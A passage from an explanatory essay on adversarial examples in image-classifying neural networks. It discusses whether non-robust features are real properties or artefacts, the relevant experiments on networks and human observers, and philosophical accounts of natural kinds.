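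The removal was far from perfect, since the new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. When the researchers doubled the size of the perturbations, the new network's accuracy fell to 21.9%, compared with 70.9% for the other. Nobody can list the features that a network doesn't use, so the researchers could only make those features unrelated to the label by starting from random photographs.

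### Training on labels that look wrong

A different experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is more surprising. They changed a photograph of, say, a dog slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a frog, and then labelled it "frog". They did this for the whole training set, which to a person would look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

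In one version, the researchers chose each new label at random, so what people see in the pictures was almost useless for predicting the labels. In another, they replaced each label with the next one in a fixed list, so all the dogs were labeled as frogs. This is a harder test, because a network that learned what dogs look like to people would call every dog in the test set a frog.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly after training with random labels, and 43.7% after training with shifted labels. Guessing would give 10%. With shifted labels, only the patterns that the perturbations had added to the training set could have led the network to the correct answers.

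The results were higher on a set of larger photographs from ImageNet, at 87.9% and 64.4%, but they are harder to interpret. The researchers had merged 203 ImageNet classes into nine, and 118 of the 203 were dog breeds. If the test set had the same proportions, always answering "dog" would have been right more than half the time.

This design shows that the patterns aren't only noise in one training set. Suppose the training photographs of frogs happened to contain a certain faint speckle more often than the others did. A network might learn to associate the speckle with frogs, and a perturbation could then add it to a photograph of a dog. But new photographs of frogs would be no more likely than other photographs to have the speckle, so a network that had learned only such accidents would do no better than chance on new photographs. The researchers hadn't used the test photographs to train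 either network or make the perturbations. The patterns must therefore also occur in new photographs of frogs.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured accuracy on a newer set of test photographs that other researchers had collected for the same ten classes. Accuracy was 55% after training with random labels and 44% after training with shifted labels.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may also have made the dogs slightly more frog-like in ways people could recognize, and that this may explain a small part of the result with random labels. It can't easily explain the result with shifted labels, because learning from the recognizable features in those pictures would have led the network to the wrong class. When they repeated that version with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test photographs and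 the shifted label for 65.5%, so it had mostly learned to call dogs frogs. It learned from the features people can see because the pictures no longer had non-robust features that predicted the new labels.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images scored 59% at classifying microscope images of tissue (guessing would give 11%) and 82% at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (guessing would give 50%). The effect therefore extends beyond photographs of everyday objects.

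These experiments show that some perturbations work by changing useful features, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that change useful features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws in one network. The experiments also don't show whether the useful patterns belong to the frogs or are artefacts, as Buckner suspects some are.

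Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether shared non-robust features explain why one perturbation misleads several networks. They trained networks of five designs on shifted-label pictures made with a single network. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often adversarial examples made with the original network misled ordinary networks of that design. Five designs is a small sample, but this result would be expected if the networks had learned the same features. It also means that two networks can agree partly because of features that people don't use, which a similarity score would not reveal.

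### A version of grue that the data favour

Buckner compares these findings to Goodman's riddle. Speakers of "green" and "grue" disagree only about emeralds examined after time *t*. Similarly, a person and an ordinary network agree about most unaltered photographs but disagree about altered ones. *Natural Jammers* (2026) also identifies unaltered photographs that ordinary networks misclassify because of non-robust features, and on which adversarially trained networks do better.

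The parallel is limited because the emeralds examined before *t* support "green" and "grue" equally, whereas photographs give more support to the sorting that people find odd. Networks that avoid non-robust features usually do worse on new, unaltered photographs. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a classifier that ignored them would be correct 95% of the time instead of 99.87%.

Real networks also tend to lose accuracy when they are trained adversarially. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered pictures, the adversarially trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. Giving up useful features may not explain the whole loss, because adversarial training is also more difficult and may need more data.

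Quine defended our innate sense of similarity on the grounds that it is useful. Predictive features that people can't see make this defence harder. Buckner points out that someone who accepts it has little reason to reject such a feature merely because people can't see it.

However, the features may predict well only on pictures that resemble the training pictures. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded medical images. On the tissue images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 76% to 46%. The adversarially trained networks also did better on degraded images in three of the other four sets, with pneumonia X-rays the exception. Non-robust features can therefore be natural for one set of data but stop being useful after a fairly ordinary change in image quality. One might expect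 a feature that marked a real division among tissues to survive slight blurring, though blurring can also hide real details.

### How vulnerable current systems are

Networks with ordinary training still have almost no resistance to adversarial perturbations. In the medical study, their accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, while adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%.

Models that learn from both pictures and text still have this problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that altered images misled GPT-6 Astra 60% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97%. However, people can sometimes notice such alterations.

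Adversarial training helps a great deal, but even the best networks still make many errors. In Bunzel's survey of networks published between 2018 and 2024, the most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs, and 75.3% when each colour value could be changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps, 30 networks averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 46.7% on perturbed ones.

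Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four strong adversarially trained networks, which kept 42% to 62% accuracy on perturbed ImageNet photographs. Such networks resisted small changes but did not sort pictures as people do. On images designed to make pairs of these four disagree, 17 other adversarially trained networks matched people's choices between two labels 67% of the time, while people matched one another 81% of the time.

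## Whether those features are real properties or artefacts

A faint pattern may help networks recognize frogs because frogs really have it, or because of how cameras, networks or training methods work. Either way, the pattern predicts the right label on new photographs, so we can't tell which explanation is right from predictive success alone. Buckner argues that researchers therefore need a theory of artefacts.

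### Signal, noise and artefact

Quine defended human judgements of similarity because they are useful, but Buckner suggests that in some sciences, features people can't recognize may be more useful. His main example is protein folding. A network that predicts a protein's final shape may rely on complicated patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids, which chemists can't grasp intuitively. If those patterns gave better predictions, Quine's pragmatic argument would support using them, and human judgements of similarity would lose their special status.

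Researchers at first attributed adversarial examples to noise, meaning accidents of one training set. Ilyas and colleagues then found that some of the patterns also occur in new photographs. Buckner thinks this doesn't settle whether the patterns are real properties of frogs or trucks, because artefacts can be predictive too. A lens flare is a good guide to where a light source is and how bright it is, but the flare's shape and colour come largely from the lens. He also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras anywhere else during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it was not a property of the forest.

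The Gibbs phenomenon, an artefact from signal processing, is closer to what might happen in a network. If we approximate a sudden jump in a signal with a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot is an excellent guide to where the jump is, even though it gives the wrong height for the signal there. A network's layers also build complicated functions out of simple ones, so they could produce similar artefacts.

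But we can't call a pattern an artefact merely because people can't see it. Many animals have a fourth kind of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to us may have contrasts that matter to a bird's mate. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact can depend on someone's purpose. Lens flares spoil most photographs, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted hundreds of them in a *Star Trek* film. Real divisions among things don't depend on anyone's purpose, so "artefact" is an awkward opposite of "natural in the world". The idea is more useful here if we ask only whether the frog or the method produces the pattern.

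Buckner proposes looking for the design choices that produce a pattern. For example, researchers have traced the checkerboard textures in some computer-generated pictures to the way the network enlarges an image. He also recommends triangulation, applying very different methods to the same data and trusting what they all find. Finally, researchers can intervene on the pattern itself. If altering a pattern in a protein produced the fold that a network predicted, the pattern would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

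Intervention is difficult to apply to photographs. Changing a faint pattern in a picture of a frog and painting out the frog's legs both leave the frog itself unchanged, so these edits don't show which feature is a real property of the frog. Most of the experiments therefore look for what causes such patterns or test whether they appear under different methods.

### Perturbations that use no shared feature

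Some perturbations exploit flaws in a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes to pictures that made one network give a chosen wrong answer while ten others kept giving the right one. The ten had the same design but different random starting weights. He then tested the altered pictures on a network not used in the search. He also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' shifted-label experiment with these pictures.

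| Result on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the network under attack | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Mislead a new network in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After training on them, a network gives the correct label | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After training on them, a network gives the shifted label | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures mostly learned to call dogs frogs, so his perturbations contained almost nothing that helps recognize a real frog. He calls such cases "bugs".

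He also built a task with no faint features. A network had to tell nearly black squares (pixel values near −1) from nearly white ones (near 1), but one in ten training labels was wrong. A simple brightness rule still classifies the squares correctly when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. A network trained until it had memorized even the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after changes of just 0.01. The same network had been robust after one pass through the training data, so its vulnerability came from memorizing the errors.

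Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. He points out that for any robust feature, we can define a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural pictures and differs only on altered ones, as in Goodman's riddle. By that definition every dataset has useful non-robust features, so only experiments can show which of them networks learn.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that the result supports their view, because a new network learns nothing useful from perturbations that don't mislead other networks.

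Two other replies question what the relabelling experiments show. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new labels were random. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the version with shifted labels already rules out this explanation. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all wrongly labelled and found that it still classified new pictures well. He regards the original experiments as a special case of learning from a model's errors.

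Engstrom and colleagues reply that such errors carry information about useful features. If a network labels a horse on grass "frog", a second network can learn from this that green backgrounds go with frogs. That seems right, but a feature's usefulness proves little, because a green background is a real property of many frog photographs without being part of a frog.

To find out how common bugs are, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compares each network with four others that differ only in their starting weights. It scores each perturbation by how much it changes the four networks' average answer, where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as between two ordinary pictures from the two classes. Among successful perturbations of one step out of 255, 64% scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at three steps, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight. The smallest successful perturbations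 are therefore mostly bugs, while larger ones mostly use features that the networks share.

Bugs of Nakkiran's kind are also more easily disrupted than ordinary perturbations. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, the network returned to the correct answer 86% of the time for these bugs, while ordinary perturbations still produced the wrong answer 95% of the time.

But the four comparison networks had the same design, data and training method as the attacked network. If that method produced an artefact, all five networks would probably share it. The comparison can therefore show whether a feature is peculiar to one network, but not whether a shared feature is an artefact.

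### Features that depend on the kind of training

Checking features across training methods requires methods that differ more from one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared training on labels with three kinds of self-supervised learning: matching altered views of a picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise (the method behind many image generators). They argue that a truly useful feature should help under all four methods.

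They rebuilt photographs by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, so that in one set mainly robust features predicted the labels and in another mainly non-robust ones did. They trained networks on each set, fitted a simple classifier to the networks' representations, and tested it on ordinary photographs. Their measure is

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on rebuilt pictures / accuracy after training on the originals

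Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every kind of training, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On a collection with 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 when training used labels but 0.141 when it used noise removal, where robust features scored 0.861.

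This conclusion may be too strong. Each non-robust picture still looks like the unrelated photograph it was rebuilt from. Training on labels rewards a network for finding the faint pattern, whereas self-supervised training rewards it for representing whatever is prominent. A faint but real mark, such as a slight difference in the veins of a beetle's wings, might therefore fail the same test. The score of 0.307 is also better than guessing, which would score about 0.11 if accuracy with the original photographs were 90%.

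A second experiment avoids the problem of faintness, because all its networks had learned from ordinary photographs. Perturbations made for a network trained on labels usually misled networks of other designs that were also trained on labels, but seldom misled networks trained in a different way, even those of the same design.

This is good evidence that the kind of training matters more than the network's design, and it counts against calling these features natural for the data. It is weaker evidence that they are artefacts, because different kinds of training could lead networks to detect different real properties, much as birds and people see different contrasts in the same feathers.

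### Small parts of visible patterns

Non-robust features may also be less alien than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of them respond to small parts of patterns people recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A slight change to the pixels could disrupt a network's response to that texture. The change by itself would look like noise, even though the network had been responding to a real part of the dog.

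Researchers tested this by training networks on altered pictures with random new labels, so that mainly non-robust features predicted the labels. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features that predict the label. If the two sorts of feature had nothing in common, the networks would do no better than chance.

The table shows accuracy on test pictures rebuilt with adversarially trained networks of varying strength. Shifted labels control for the leakage that Goh described.

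| Test pictures | Guessing | Trained with random labels | Trained with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21–23% | 11–14% |
| Nine animal classes from ImageNet | 11% | 24–31% | 22–24% |

Robust features can only lower a network's score when the labels are shifted, so Springer and colleagues treat the last column as a lower bound on the overlap between the two kinds of feature. The CIFAR-10 figures are barely above chance, so most of the evidence comes from the animal pictures.

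The rebuilt test pictures may still have contained some ordinary non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives some support to this objection. A network trained on such pictures classified only 2% correctly after eight-step perturbations, compared with 62% for an adversarially trained network. About 90% of the successful perturbations involved features shared with similar networks, so the non-robust features had apparently returned. But the study's explanation is that robust features are themselves made up of many non-robust ones, which agrees with Springer and colleagues. If so, rebuilding pictures cannot fully separate the two.

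Springer and colleagues also found that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. An ordinary network classified 58% of test pictures correctly when another ordinary network had guided the rebuilding, and 80% when the guiding network had received slight adversarial training. With much stronger adversarial training the figure fell to 56%, perhaps because the guiding network had stopped using some useful features. There is thus somewhat better reason to consider features natural for the data if they survive very small changes.

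### Interference between stored features

A perturbation could also work without using any pattern found in frogs. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and a direction *vᵢ* of length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

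reading*ⱼ* = *aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*), summed over all *i* other than *j*

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once. But if 100 features unrelated to frogs each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, raising the strength of each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1, to the frog reading, which may be as much as a real frog would add. This differs from the earlier example of 10,000 weak features, where each feature slightly predicted the label.

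Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to represent several classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They calculated the most damaging perturbation using only the overlaps between features. A standard search for adversarial examples found almost the same perturbation, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

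The same experiments weaken the inference from shared errors to real features. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of perturbations carried over between networks. When correlations among the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% carried over. The networks made the same errors because they had compressed the same data in the same way, not because the errors followed a real pattern in the things themselves. Many networks can therefore share an artefact that is determined by their data.

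It is less clear how much interference explains in ordinary image networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between classes to predict how a perturbation aimed at one class would affect the others. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 when the final layer had two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, a heavy penalty on large connection strengths raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, apparently because the network used fewer of its dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

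Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an ordinary image network, so they trained a second network to reconstruct its representations from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, as expected if those versions had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, strongly perturbed pictures also activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered ones.

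This evidence is indirect because Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its vulnerability changed. Their explanation of the relabelling experiments is also untested. They suggest that a perturbation combines traces of useful features in an unnatural way, and that a new network can learn from those traces. If so, the combination would be an artefact even though its parts were real.

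### Concepts that people can learn

People can learn to use some concepts that networks found first. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the internal representations of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They selected concepts that seemed new to human chess and showed four grandmasters example positions with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often than before. With only four players, practice could account for some of the improvement.

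A grandmaster can see everything on the board that AlphaZero takes into account, so the difficulty is noticing what matters. The differences that make up a non-robust feature may be too faint for people to see. Chess also provides an independent check, because a concept that helps people beat other opponents is unlikely to be an artefact of one program. Still, a learnable concept isn't necessarily natural, since people invented the rules of chess. There are also real differences that we can't learn to see, such as the contrasts in the bird's plumage.

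Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. By that definition, AlphaZero's ideas became human concepts once a grandmaster could use and explain them. He says that part of a network represents a concept if it responds to instances of the concept and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. A useful non-robust feature of frogs seems to meet both conditions, since the network responds to it in ordinary frog photographs and changing it changes the network's answer, but a bug doesn't because no real frogs have it.

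Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and he speculates that many more of the useful ones are non-human. He applies the same standard to claims that networks learn human concepts. In one well-known study that matched single units to concepts, the best examples overlapped by at most 30% with the regions people had marked, and an overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match.

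He also thinks adversarial examples show that networks often fail to learn which features should take precedence and which have a causal role. An animal shaped like a panda should be classified as a panda even if its fur has a gibbon-like texture. Similarly, people with more pets may be more likely to repay loans, but buying another pet wouldn't make anyone more creditworthy. This is close to Buckner's point about intervention, since a feature can be a good predictor of a result even if changing the feature wouldn't change the result.

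### Which standards non-robust features meet

Bugs don't usefully meet any of the philosophers' standards, because they don't support predictions even about new photographs. The table shows how the standards apply to non-robust features that do support such predictions.

| Standard | Does a useful non-robust feature meet it? |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment (Goodman) | No. People have no record of projecting the class it picks out, which includes altered pictures of dogs. |
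| Innate similarity (Quine) | No. People can't see the difference it depends on. |
| Scientific similarity (Quine) | Not yet for photographs. A pattern in proteins might, if biologists could use it to control folding. |
| Perfect naturalness (Lewis) | Unknown. It isn't a basic physical property, but its definition could be shorter than that of "frog". |
| Property clusters (Boyd) | Sometimes. The texture of a dog's nose has a cause in the dog, but interference has its cause in the network. |
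| Graded projectibility | Yes, to a small degree. It predicts labels on similar photographs, but often fails when image quality changes. |
| Convexity (Gärdenfors) | No. In a space built from human judgments, the original and altered pictures lie at almost the same point. |

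## Altered-image experiments on human observers

Non-robust features, which predict labels but reverse after tiny changes to a picture, fail Quine's first standard only if people can't detect those changes. Psychologists have tested this by showing people altered pictures. If the alterations don't affect people's answers, people and networks differ in kind, at least in this respect. If the alterations push people slightly toward the mistakes networks make, the difference may be one of degree.

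### Small changes that bias people's choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some pictures to mislead ten networks at once, changing colour values by 32 steps out of 255. They also blurred the networks' input away from the centre, as the eye does.

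Any visible noise might cause errors, so the researchers used two controls. In one, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which made it almost harmless to networks. People made more errors with the original alteration than with the upside-down one in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person's results on each pair of classes as one case. In the other control, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane. When the researchers had altered the aeroplane towards "dog", people chose "dog" more than half the time, which damage to the picture alone wouldn't explain.

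The effect was fairly small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and estimates that the alterations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control.

They also ran larger experiments with no time limit. In one, 389 people compared two altered copies of the same picture. Both copies might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds people had to pick the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices between the same two copies changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the clearer one.

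When no colour value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy that the alterations favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the alterations chose it on 85.3%. Larger changes affected people more, and across all sizes they chose the favoured copy an average of 5 to 7 percentage points more often than by guessing. But people asked to name a single altered picture made few errors, even after changes of 16 steps.

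People are therefore at least slightly sensitive to these patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks both pick up subtle statistical regularities in natural images, and alterations made with two very different network designs both influenced people. That would be some evidence that the patterns are natural for the data, but it is weak evidence about human categories, because the patterns affected people's choices mainly when nothing else distinguished the two pictures.

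### Do forced choices exaggerate agreement?

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported much stronger agreement. Its eight experiments involved 1,800 people, and most used "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a program modifies until a network confidently gives them a label such as "bagel". People guessed which label the network had chosen. When the alternative was a random label, 98% of people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did, and the result was similar when people were simply asked what the image was.

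Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people who beat chance doesn't measure how often people agree with the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who chose the machine's label only twice counted as agreeing with it. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing too. On average, people matched the machine on 10% of the images, and none of the 335 people matched it on half of them.

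The other labels people can choose from also matter. One image that a network labelled "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve. "Volcano" is a sensible guess if the other options are random, but much less obvious if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also have a glowing orange curve.

| Study | Task | Agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
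| Zhou and Firestone | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Network's label and three random ones | 50% | 25% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Network's label and three that also fit the image | 28.5% | 25% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Which of three noise-like images matches a label | At chance | 33% |

Zhou and Firestone pointed out that networks face a forced choice too. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a network has to pick a label from its list. This makes the networks' answers less bizarre, but it doesn't explain why a network assigns more than 99% confidence to "volcano" when "lighter" is also on its list.

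They also argued that people may miss the faintest alterations because of the limits of their eyes, not because their concepts differ from the network's. Some alterations are too small for a monitor to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail after changes anyone can see, such as an unusual pose. Their final experiment used 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Despite this agreement among networks, people chose the networks' label less often than chance when the other options also fitted the image.

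### Texture against shape

People and networks can also differ in how much weight they give to features that both detect. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock, and recorded which of the two people and networks named. Their set contains 1,280 of these images. The usual score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

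*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people score about 96%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, an older network that researchers still often use for comparison, chooses the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

This contrast may be partly due to the images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes or the textures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's agreement with one another was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. People may therefore choose the shape partly because they can't tell what the texture is. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture also fills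 the background, which favours it in networks. They also say that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and tested 20 people and a range of networks. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, so it relies on texture less than the conflict images suggest. When they cut the photographs into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy, while people kept 76%. The same network design kept 62% after more modern training. Because better training narrowed the gap this much, the difference between people and networks looks more like one of degree than of kind.

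For newer models, the result depends on the test. Kim and colleagues made separate images for shape and texture, and all six versions of OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 that they tested favoured shape. Because these images never put the two cues in conflict, the test measures how well a network can use each cue more than which one it relies on. With conflict images, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still mostly classify by texture, while networks trained with help from language shift markedly towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that models that answer in words tend to use shape, but the wording of the question can move them towards texture with little loss of accuracy.

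Shape bias also depends on the training goal and the kind of picture. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks of one design to classify pictures, to model what pictures look like, or to do a mixture of both. The networks whose shape bias was closest to people's were trained on a mixture. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on everyday photographs rely most on shape, while those trained on medical images rely more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images rely more on texture. A preference for shape therefore seems natural only for some kinds of data.

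### What robust training changes

Adversarial training strongly affects whether people respond to a network's alterations to pictures. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They limited each alteration to a Euclidean length of 30, calculated over the changes to a picture's 150,528 colour values, which range from 0 to 1. An alteration of this size spread evenly would change every value by about 20 steps out of 255, though it could also be concentrated in one part of the picture. Random noise of this size doesn't stop people recognizing a picture, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

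Alterations made with an ordinary network hardly affected people. With an adversarially trained network of the same design, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The forced-choice format can't easily explain this, because people had the same nine options when the ordinary network's alterations failed. Blending in photographs of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the changes, also failed to change people's answers.

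The earlier example with 10,000 weak features and one strong feature suggests why the two networks differ. Shifts that look like noise can mislead a classifier that relies on the weak features, but one that relies on the strong feature changes its answer only if that feature moves by more than 1. In a photograph, moving the strong feature that far might mean drawing in a dog's ears or muzzle. Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on anything that a small change can reverse. It specifies only which changes people consider too small to matter, and nothing about features such as ears. After this training, an alteration must produce larger, more coherent patterns to change the network's answer, and people can see those patterns too.

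People still needed alterations about twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did for the same disruption, but this is a difference of degree. The experiment is good evidence that people and the network share some of the features behind their categories, because the network had found features that make people say "dog". This holds even if adding a dog's features to a picture turns it into a picture of a dog, so that the people weren't fooled at all.

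A stronger preference for shape probably doesn't fully explain this benefit. Adversarial training greatly increases shape bias on the conflict images, but Kim and colleagues found no significant change on their own images. A later study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), uses images on the boundaries between networks' categories to investigate why individual people disagree.

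### Images that only the network recognizes

An adversarial example looks the same to people but different to a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images of the opposite kind. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same response in some layer of a network as a natural picture does, whatever it looks like to people. The researchers started with random noise, *x*′, and adjusted it to minimize

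|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| / |*f*(*x*)|

where *x* is the natural picture and *f* gives the layer's response. For the toy network that represents a robin as (4, 1), any image that also produces (4, 1) would be a metamer of the robin, even if it looked like television static.

All later layers then respond to the two images in nearly the same way, so the network gives both the same label. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should also recognize the metamer. Groups of about 20 people tried to match each metamer to one of 16 classes. They did well with metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell almost to chance with those from the last layers of ten vision networks. Speech-recognition networks gave a similar result with spoken words. Forced choice makes the mismatch look smaller than it is, because people can sometimes pick the right class from a badly distorted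 image.

Training on labels and reliance on texture don't explain why people fail to recognize the networks' metamers. Metamers were also unrecognizable for self-supervised networks and for networks trained on pictures with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable, but training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not. Metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognize than natural pictures. Among 25 of these networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (ρ = 0.31), so something other than robustness seems to produce the benefit.

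Other networks usually couldn't recognize an ordinary network's late-layer metamers either. Much of what an ordinary network ignores is therefore specific to that network, which counts against any strong claim that networks converge. Both people and other networks recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiarities.

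This is the best evidence in these experiments for a difference in kind, but each person's visual system might also ignore some differences that nobody else's does. Researchers can't yet make metamers for a person in the same way, because they would need access to the person's brain responses. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses people's judgments as feedback instead. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and design greatly reduce networks' peculiarities, so a system can recognize things without having so many. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people have no such peculiarities.

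Metamers that start as noise are also very different from the photographs that networks learn from. They show that a network's "dog" category includes many images that no person would call a dog. A network with such a category could still sort every real photograph of a dog as people do.
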